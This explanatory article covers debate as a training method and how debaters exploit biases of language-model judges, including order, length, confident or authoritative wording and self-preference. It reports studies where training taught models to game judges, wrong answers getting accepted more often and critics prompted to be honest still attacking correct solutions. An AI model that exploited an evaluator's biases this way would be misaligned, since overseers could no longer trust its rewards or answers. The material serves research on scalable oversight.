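# How trained AI debaters exploit the biases of language-model judges

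## How a debate is used to train a model

Debate is a method for training language models on questions whose answers people find hard to check. Two copies of a model, called the debaters, argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and training makes the model more likely to argue the way the winner did. The judge can be a person, but training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give, so the judge is usually another language model, and usually a weaker one than the debaters. Weak judges make mistakes, and a debater can win by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right. Researchers call this judge exploitation or judge hacking. It is a kind of reward hacking, in which a trained system raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure.

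### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way around a limit on training by human approval. Someone who could not program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one, so their approval works as a training signal. It stops working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. In a debate, a second copy of the model looks for the flaw, the first copy replies, and they continue until the dispute comes down to something the person can judge.

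Both debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may be the same). They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The debate is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both debaters picked the strongest objections they could find, the judge only has to follow this one line of dispute to its end, rather than weigh every reason for or against each place.

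This all rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar faces an equally able opponent with every reason to expose the lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone). They support this hope with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that runs in polynomial time (roughly, an algorithm that stays practical as questions grow) can settle problems in the class NP by checking answers from a single model. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. The theorem requires perfect play and a judge that applies its rule without error, and Irving and colleagues are clear that real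 systems will have neither. They left open the empirical question of whether people are good enough judges.

The 2018 paper's one experiment with machine players used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The researchers trained the judge beforehand and kept it unchanged while the debaters learned, which makes it a frozen judge. Training it together with the debaters would have required knowing the truth during the game, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge. Later work has mostly used frozen judges too. The paper also anticipated that, because human time is expensive, models trained to predict human verdicts could judge most of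 the debates.

### What the reward pays for

Debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, whether or not they are right. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, the first player's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. Neither expression includes the correct answer, so truth can affect the payoffs only through the judge's behaviour. The paper proves that the player with the correct answer can expect the larger payoff if the judge satisfies a formal definition, but this guarantee does not automatically extend to a language model acting as the judge.

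Irving and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. But nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could apply, and two debaters who are rewarded together could agree on a consistent set of lies. Irving and colleagues therefore kept the debate competitive, so training still depends on the judge.

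### One training step

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the procedure used at Google DeepMind. RLAIF is training on the verdicts of an AI judge. One debater, the proposer, offers an answer, and the other, the critic, argues against it.

1. The program draws a question, in this case a competition-style mathematics problem.
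2. The model, in the role of proposer, reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
3. The same model, under a different prompt, takes the role of critic. It reads the question and the solution and writes a short critique.
4. The judge, a smaller model, reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
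5. The share of votes for the proposer is the reward r. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 1 − r, or 0.25.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. It leaves the judge alone.

The rewards here add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing either side's incentives. Debaters also receive penalties, separate from r, for overlong critiques and badly formatted output.

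To have outputs to compare in the sixth step, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, and has the model write several versions of the chosen turn. Each version gets its own verdict. Because the turn is chosen at random, about half of the data in a batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. Both halves update the same weights, so one model learns from playing both sides, which is called self-play.

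The algorithm never uses an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers. The update would be the same even if all six votes in the example were mistaken. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but in their debate runs they used it only for measurement.

Other experiments carry out these steps differently. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the judge's confidence in a debater's side at the end of the debate as the reward, and trained on pairs of speeches for the same side, one of which had earned a higher reward than the other. Best-of-n is a substitute for training that takes less compute. The model writes n versions of an argument and keeps the one that a judge, or a model imitating the judge, scores highest. The model itself doesn't change, but the arguments that reach the judge have been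 selected for persuasiveness.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the proposer's first answer matters when the trained model is used. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the proposer ends up accurate.

### Who chooses the answer

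In the 2018 game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Many experiments with language models assign the sides instead. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took reading-comprehension questions about short stories and gave one debater the correct answer to defend and the other the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Arnesen and colleagues used the same kind of task. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement on every question and makes the judge easy to score. But because the answers are fixed before the debate begins, training can only change how well the debaters argue for them, not how accurate they are.

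In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes its own answer, so it may learn to write better ones. This design is also closer to how people would use the trained model. But the critic still has an assigned side in effect, because it earns 1 − r whether the solution is right or wrong, and it gives up reward if it truthfully confirms a correct solution. Open debate, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, falls between the two designs. One debater argues for the answer that the model itself prefers, and the other has to argue for the opposite answer.

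The order of the turns varies too. In experiments with assigned sides, the two debaters usually write at the same time and see each other's arguments only in the next round. A critic reads the proposer's solution before writing, so it can tailor its attack. Some versions then let the proposer reply.

### Training without an opponent

To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues let the judge question the consultant, but Arnesen and colleagues did not. Both assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half. A model free to choose its answer would often be right, so this assignment makes consultancy a severe test and probably an easy baseline for debate to beat.

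Consultancy is meant as a worst case of a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two forms. In the first, a language model compares pairs of answers, and its preferences are used to train a separate scoring model, which supplies the reward. In the second, the language model itself rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The paper estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a model does. The main questions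 are then how far the two probabilities differ and how the difference affects training. RLAIF with a judge that reads one solution and accepts or rejects it is a proposer-critic debate without the critic, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used it as their baseline.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without a judge. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, in which a checking function gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. This works for mathematics problems with a known answer. Debate researchers use RLVR results as an approximate ceiling on how accurate the model could become if the reward tracked correctness directly.

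| Set-up | Who argues | Who picks the answer | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | Two debaters | The experimenters | The judge's choice between two answers |
| Proposer-critic debate | Proposer and critic | The proposer | The judge's verdict on the proposer's answer |
| Consultancy | One consultant | Usually the experimenters | The judge's verdict on the consultant's answer |
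| RLAIF | One model | The model | A language model's preference, score or verdict |
| RLVR | One model | The model | A check against the answer key |

### Four measures

Win rate is the share of debates that the judge awards to a debater. Khan and colleagues could use it to identify the more persuasive debaters because it doesn't require an answer key. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results. In self-play, the win rate can stay flat while both sides improve, so researchers also set earlier and later versions of a model against each other. In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer's win rate is the rate at which the judge accepts its answers.

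Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that agree with the answer key, and proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that agree with it. The two can differ widely. If a proposer is right on 90 questions out of 100 and the judge rejects every answer, proposer accuracy is 90% and judge accuracy is 10%.

Judge accuracy has a weakness of its own. Suppose again that 90 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts nine in ten answers of either kind, paying no attention to whether they are right. It accepts 81 correct answers and rejects one wrong one, for an accuracy of 82%. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of the same verdicts is zero. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation between verdict and truth, and its formula is

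$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{A \times R \times C \times W}}$$

TP (true positives) is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and TN (true negatives) is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP (false positives) is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN (false negatives) is the number of correct answers it rejects. Under the root, A = TP + FP is the number of answers the judge accepts, R = TN + FN the number it rejects, C = TP + FN the number that are correct, and W = TN + FP the number that are wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the measure because it is high only when all four counts are good.

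An invented example shows what exploitation does to these numbers. Of 100 answers, 50 are correct, both before and after training.

| | Before exploitation | After exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 40 | 50 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 40 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate (proposer's win rate) | 50% | 90% |
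| Proposer accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| MCC | 0.6 | 0.33 |

Before exploitation, the numerator is 40 × 40 − 10 × 10 = 1,500 and the denominator is 2,500, which gives 0.6. Afterwards, the numerator is 50 × 10 − 40 × 0 = 500 and the denominator is 1,500, which gives 0.33. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though it is no better at answering questions.

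The MCC also falls in the opposite case. If a critic persuades the judge to reject all 50 wrong answers and 40 of the correct ones, the acceptance rate drops to 10% and the MCC is again 0.33. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore use a falling MCC during training as their working definition of reward hacking. This definition is reasonable but imperfect. If a proposer stops making obvious mistakes, the judge has only subtle ones left to find, and the MCC could fall somewhat even if no debater had learned to exploit anything.

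## What language-model judges favour besides the truth

A judge bias is a tendency to favour some feature of an answer that does not make it more correct. Researchers measure a bias by changing the feature, leaving the content alone, and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this test for 12 biases. The four that matter most for debate are favouring an answer for its position, its length, its confident tone, or its similarity to the judge's own writing.

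Studies measure these biases in several ways that are easy to confuse. A signed score is the share of verdicts in favour of the answer with a given feature minus the share against it, so zero means no net preference. A reversal rate is the share of verdicts that change, in either direction, when the feature changes. A judge can have a high reversal rate and still have a signed score of zero if its reversals go equally in both directions. Other studies attach the feature to a wrong answer and report how often the judge still picks the right one.

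### Position

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test is to ask the judge for a verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

Early language-model judges often changed their verdict when the order of two answers was swapped. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had one model answer each question twice to produce pairs of similar answers. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first.

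Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five newer judges and found signed scores of at most 0.04, which he calls negligible and attributes to better training. But his test was easy, because the two answers in each pair were identical. Zheng and colleagues had found that their judges always declared a tie between identical answers but did badly on answers that were merely similar.

Recent judges still reverse their verdicts fairly often when the order of two different answers is swapped. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders 87.4% of the time, Gemma 4 83.7% and gpt-oss-120b 80.0%. Chance probably explains little of this inconsistency, because the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from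 a model's output. Soumik also found signs of order effects in pairs that were not identical. When he counted every disagreement between the two orders as a tie, 32.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts were ties, though some of those may have been ties in both orders.

The order of the answers seems to matter most when the judge must choose between answers it can barely tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges compared summaries on one criterion at a time. Adding a reflection step to the prompt raised DeepSeek V3.1's bias rate on informativeness from 18.6% to 24.3%, but lowered it from 10.9% to 0.2% on coherence, where the model now called summaries equal more often.

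Position bias has probably shrunk since 2023, but the difference between these numbers doesn't directly measure the improvement, because the studies used different pairs of answers.

### Length

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Researchers measure it by padding an answer and asking the judge to compare the padded version with the original.

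Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. This doubled the length of each list without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

Soumik ran a similar test with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. Three of the judges favoured the padded answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones (−0.12), but these scores reflect net differences of only two and six verdicts, so neither is good evidence of a real preference for shorter answers.

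| Judge | Length score | Markdown score | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

(The markdown scores and the combined prompt come up further on.)

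Longer answers are often better, so Soumik added a control in which he cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, removing real content. All five judges preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of cases. The judges that reward padding can therefore still detect missing content.

A judge may also choose the shorter answer when it is plainly right. On grade-school mathematics problems that tested for length bias, Yin and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b chose the correct answer 95.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 94.0%, and Gemma 4 only 76.4%.

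*Auditing the Judge*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from cases in which people and a judge disagreed, whereas most studies start from a list of suspected biases. The researchers looked for features of the answers that would explain the disagreements. They then took cases in which people and the judge agreed, changed one feature of the answers, and recorded shifts in the verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, a news report on the November preprint, they drew on 1,830 unanimous disagreements from five public datasets. Changing the length of an answer reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of tests.

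That result can be consistent with Soumik's near-zero score for the same model, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the signed score but all count toward the reversal rate. Changing the length of a real answer also tends to add or remove content, which Soumik built his pairs to prevent. Any rewording will flip some verdicts, so a reversal rate is most informative when compared with the rate for a neutral rewrite.

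### Confident tone

A judge with a bias towards confidence prefers an answer that sounds certain to one that hedges. To isolate this bias, a test changes only the words that express certainty, for example by replacing "it is possible that" with "it is definitively established that".

Yin and colleagues tested language-model judges on 500 items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from people and models. A language model rewrote the wrong answers in assertive wording and the correct ones in hedged wording. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

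The study doesn't report accuracy on the same answers before rewriting, so we can't tell from it how many of the remaining errors the wording caused. Tone can't have caused more errors than the judges made, so its effect here is between zero and about 8 percentage points.

Claimed authority misled the judges far more than confidence did. In a parallel test, also built from TruthfulQA, the wrong answers carried invented citations, institutional references and scholarly jargon, while the correct answers stayed plain. Accuracy was 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma 4, which is about chance. The questions themselves can't be the main cause, since the same judges did well on the confident versions. But the additions also changed the length and vocabulary of the answers, so the citations may not be the only cause.

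Other recent work offers limited evidence about assertiveness. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes it among 12 biases and concludes that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them, but this does not show that assertiveness in particular has a large effect. EconoTimes reports that the Microsoft-Yonsei researchers found that a professional tone reversed 15.4% of verdicts on average, but a professional tone is not necessarily assertive, since a professional answer can be full of hedges.

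There is little evidence that confident wording alone sways recent judges, and much stronger evidence that fabricated authority does. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021 and its questions are factual, so a recent judge may already be able to answer many of them. Tone could matter more when a judge can't check the claim.

### The judge's own style

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own writing above other writing of the same quality. Researchers study it by giving a judge its own answers along with answers by other models and sometimes by people, usually without telling it who wrote them.

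Zheng and colleagues found hints in 2023 that language-model judges favour their own writing. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team considered the data too limited to settle the matter. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and suggested a cause. Judges gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose next word they found easy to predict, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to that model. If this is the explanation, a judge would also favour another model's text when it found that text predictable.

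Judges may also favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. Mahbub and Feng note in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that frontier judges can distinguish their own outputs from others' without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced the self-preference. Paraphrasing an answer to remove every stylistic cue could reverse it, so the preference doesn't depend on surface wording alone.

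The broadest measurement is by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and proceeded as follows:

1. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the two scores.
2. They treated two answers to the same request as equal in quality if the averages differed by no more than 0.25.
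3. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against equally good answers by others, in both orders. A preference counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.
4. The same model also judged pairs of equally good answers written by others. In each pair the researchers marked one answer as the target and recorded how often the model chose it in both orders.
5. The self-preference score is the rate at which the model chose its own answer minus the rate at which it chose the target.

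LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, for a score of +0.307, the highest in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, and chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to zero. The 20 scores average about +0.02, so a general claim that language models prefer their own work would leave out most of the variation between them.

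Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although they argue that it does. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer serving once as the target, so a preference for long answers helps one target and hurts the other by the same amount. The baseline therefore equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A model that favours long answers and also writes them would still get a positive score.

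In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 chose the target in both orders only 10.5% of the time, which implies that it picked the same winner in both orders for roughly a fifth of the pairs. This is another sign that position bias persists in close comparisons, although the prompt allowed only a one-letter reply, which may suit a reasoning model badly.

Results from November 2026 are also mixed. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) uses three judges to separate the effect of a text from the effect of the name attached to it. It confirms self-preference overall, though Claude Sonnet again marks its own family down, and it finds that judges score a text higher under a human name than under a model's. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compares three ordinary language models, which write word by word, with three diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once. Two of the six judges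 marked down answers from models of their own type.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, trained models to have different characters and asked them to score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. This result falls near the middle of the range Yang and colleagues reported, and is evidence against assuming that a judge from the debater's own family must be badly compromised.

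### Why style is hard to separate from quality

Researchers can swap the order of two answers without changing either one, but style is harder to test in isolation. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that one can't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. A rewrite may drop a qualification or make a step clearer, so if the verdict changes, the judge may have reacted to the style or to the change in quality.

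A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, which makes bias hard to measure. Researchers commonly subtract the scores a judge gives to other models' answers from the scores it gives its own. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, criticises this method for counting real superiority as bias, and instead compares the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments. By that standard, the high marks that Qwen2.5-72B gave itself seem to reflect better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), used mathematics and programming tasks, where answers can be checked, and found that stronger models prefer their own outputs mostly because those outputs are better.

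Using a substitute measure of quality introduces its own errors. Yang and colleagues relied on two models whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap the study allowed between "equal" answers. Human experts sorted a deliberately difficult selection of answers by quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, a respectable rate that still leaves many unequal pairs in the sample. Differences in method may also explain why the studies disagree about whether more capable models show less self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds less self-preference in larger models, while Yang and colleagues find that stronger models are often no fairer.

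Soumik gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The preference for markdown, which he calls "style bias", was the largest bias he measured, ranging from 0.10 in GPT-4o to 0.76 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a preference for a format, not for the judge's own writing. Markdown may be easier to read, and correctness can't settle the choice when the content is the same, so human readers serve as a comparison. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers are very few, but the gap is wide. The Microsoft-Yonsei results point in the same direction. EconoTimes reports that recasting answers as comprehensive lists had the strongest effect of the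 five presentation features tested, with a reversal rate of 28.6% on average and 39.4% for GPT-4o.

Language-model judges and people differ most over fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a judge that combined five model configurations compared stories by reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, with stories by other models. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%). People did so 55.2% of the time and often disagreed with one another. The same kind of judge had agreed well with people in an earlier study of psychological depth, so a judge checked on older models' writing may need to be checked again on newer models' writing.

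Format matters much less when one answer is right and the other is wrong. Yin and colleagues gave wrong mathematical solutions a professional layout, with typeset equations and step headings, and left the correct ones in plain text. The judges still chose the correct solution 91.2% to 97.6% of the time. Given all these results, most of the biases probably have little effect when a judge can see which answer is right and a large effect when it can't, which is the situation debate is meant for.

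### Debiasing prompts

The simplest remedy is to change the judge's instructions. Position bias is the easiest to address, since one can ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and accept only a verdict that stays the same. Soumik compared nine strategies, including this one, a scoring rubric, and a request to reason step by step before deciding. He scored them by their agreement with human judgments on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions.

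The best prompt, which combined all three, raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Llama 3.3-70B gained 4.5 points, but the evidence for that gain was weaker. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed little.

Prompts that improved agreement did not always reduce bias. The combined prompt slightly raised Claude's markdown bias, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered it to 0.49, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, which still leaves a strong preference. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge.

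Some of the prompts also lowered accuracy when Soumik tried them on LLMBar, where each pair contains one clearly better answer and one that is superficially attractive. Judging each pair in both orders and calling disagreements ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points, because it discarded correct verdicts. The combined prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning, however, raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

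Yin and colleagues tested two simpler methods. The first was to warn the judge about a specific bias in advance. Against fabricated authority, this raised Gemma 4's score from 51.0% to 74.8% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 78.8% to 90.6%, but it did not reduce Gemma's length bias. The second was to have the judge criticise its first verdict and decide again. This raised Gemma's score on length bias from 76.4% to 91.6% and improved scores for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

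Self-critique worked less well on authority bias. Of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong in the authority cases, self-critique corrected 28 and the advance warning corrected 62. In its critiques, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still declared the verdict unbiased on the grounds that the answer was relevant to the question.

All these gains are on fixed sets of answers. Neither study had a model learning to get around the new prompt.

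### The same biases inside debates

Most of this evidence comes from chatbot answers, not debates. Khan and colleagues looked for the biases in debates about short stories, before testing whether more persuasive debaters help a judge find the truth. They used models from 2023, so the sizes of the biases they measured are dated, but the setting is the relevant one because the judge had not read the story.

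To test the effect of length, Khan and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament between the six resulting debaters. Debaters with more words earned higher ratings from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which the researchers call a verbosity bias. The test isolates length less well than Soumik's, because a debater with 300 words can fit in more evidence as well as more padding. One of the researchers' methods for improving arguments also made them longer, so they couldn't tell whether it won more often because the arguments were better or because they were longer. They responded with strict word limits.

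Position also affected the judge's accuracy, which could change sharply when the answers labelled A and B were swapped and the arguments stayed the same. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the worst affected, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as sensitive to position as the human judges. Judges were less confident on average when they changed their decision this way, but in a quarter of the cases Khan and colleagues counted, GPT-4-Turbo remained more than 98% confident even though it had reversed its decision. They therefore had every debate judged in both orders.

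The model judges were also consistently overconfident, meaning they were right less often than the probabilities they assigned would suggest, while human judges were underconfident. This overconfidence is separate from any bias towards confident debaters. It matters for training because some experiments, including the one by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, use the judge's confidence as the reward.

Judges also sometimes believed quotations they had been told not to trust, a weakness that resembles the trouble with fabricated citations. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified if it did not. Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations, but had to revise their prompts to make judges believe unverified ones less often. They classed this weakness as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with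 what one is told.

They found no clear evidence that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on the same model as the judge, although changing the judge did alter the rankings of some of the 20 debaters in a larger tournament. This bias is mostly not a concern in self-play, because one model writes both sides and a judge's preference for its style favours neither.

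## How training turns a judge's bias into a debating habit

Researchers usually measure judge biases on a fixed set of answers. During training, however, the model keeps writing new answers, and the judge's verdicts determine which kinds it writes more often. Even a weak bias can change how the model argues, because it favors the same kinds of answers across thousands of verdicts.

### Learning a bias without intending to

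Training can teach a debater to exploit a judge's bias even if the debater doesn't know about the bias or want to mislead anyone. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the same problem, and three of them happen to be emphatic, with bold type and phrases such as "this is clearly correct". If the judge accepts emphatic solutions slightly more often, those three earn slightly higher rewards on average. The update then makes everything about the higher-scoring solutions more likely, including their style, because the reward is a single number that doesn't indicate which feature earned it. Chance differences between the solutions would outweigh this effect on any one problem, but they average out over many problems, leaving the effect of emphasis.

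The habit can then grow quickly. Suppose, as a simplification, that each update multiplies the odds of an emphatic solution by 1.05. If one solution in ten is emphatic at the start, 56% are emphatic after 50 updates and 94% after 100. The model must already write emphatically some of the time, because training can only reinforce outputs it has produced.

Instructions to be honest don't reliably stop this. In an experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. These critics still received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and they ended up attacking solutions in the same way as critics prompted to argue against them. Rewards also overrode instructions for the proposer, which was prompted to give wrong answers but learned to solve the problems correctly, probably because that was an easier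 way to win.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones when the style is plain, and 90% of correct answers and 85% of wrong ones when it is emphatic.

| | Plain style | Emphatic style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 85% |
| Gain from being right | 40 points | 5 points |
| Acceptance rate if half the answers are correct | 60% | 87.5% |
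| MCC if half the answers are correct | 0.41 | 0.08 |

A proposer that is right half the time can raise its acceptance rate by 27.5 points by becoming emphatic. If it kept the plain style and raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%, it would gain only 4 points. Once it is emphatic, the same improvement in accuracy adds only half a point. Becoming emphatic therefore brings more reward than learning mathematics, and it removes most of the reward for learning mathematics afterwards.

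An emphatic wrong answer (85%) also does better than a plain correct one (80%). If the model writes one of each for the same question, the update will on average favour the wrong one. The emphatic style adds 45 points to a wrong answer but only 10 to a correct one, so the pressure to adopt it is strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong.

Some training algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences but helps only a little here. If each reward is a single yes-or-no verdict and half the answers are correct, the gain from being right still falls from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.15. That is about a fifth of the original incentive, compared with an eighth without the division.

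### A measured case

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured a similar change in real training runs. He trained small language models on grade-school mathematics problems, using the verdicts of frozen judges as the reward. The judges saw one solution at a time, with no critic and no answer key. For each judge, Wang set the threshold for acceptance so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and then tracked how many wrong answers got through. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

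| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, updates 101–150 | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at update 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 45% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

Wang also trained the same model on the answer key. Its accuracy didn't detectably improve, so the judges can't be the reason for the lack of progress. But its accuracy stayed near 33%, which suggests that training on the judges' verdicts caused the drops to 11% and 25%. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 points when trained on the answer key but had no comparable gain under any judge.

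The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary. In one, which the strongest Qwen judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. Wang compared lengths for one judge and found that the wrong answers it accepted were about as long as the others (186 tokens against 183, where a token is a word or part of a word). He saw no special strings or other obvious tricks. Training seems to have made the model more likely to make the kinds of mistake that the judges already tended to overlook.

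These judges had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, so they were probably easier to fool than the judges in recent debate experiments.

### How selection amplifies a small bias

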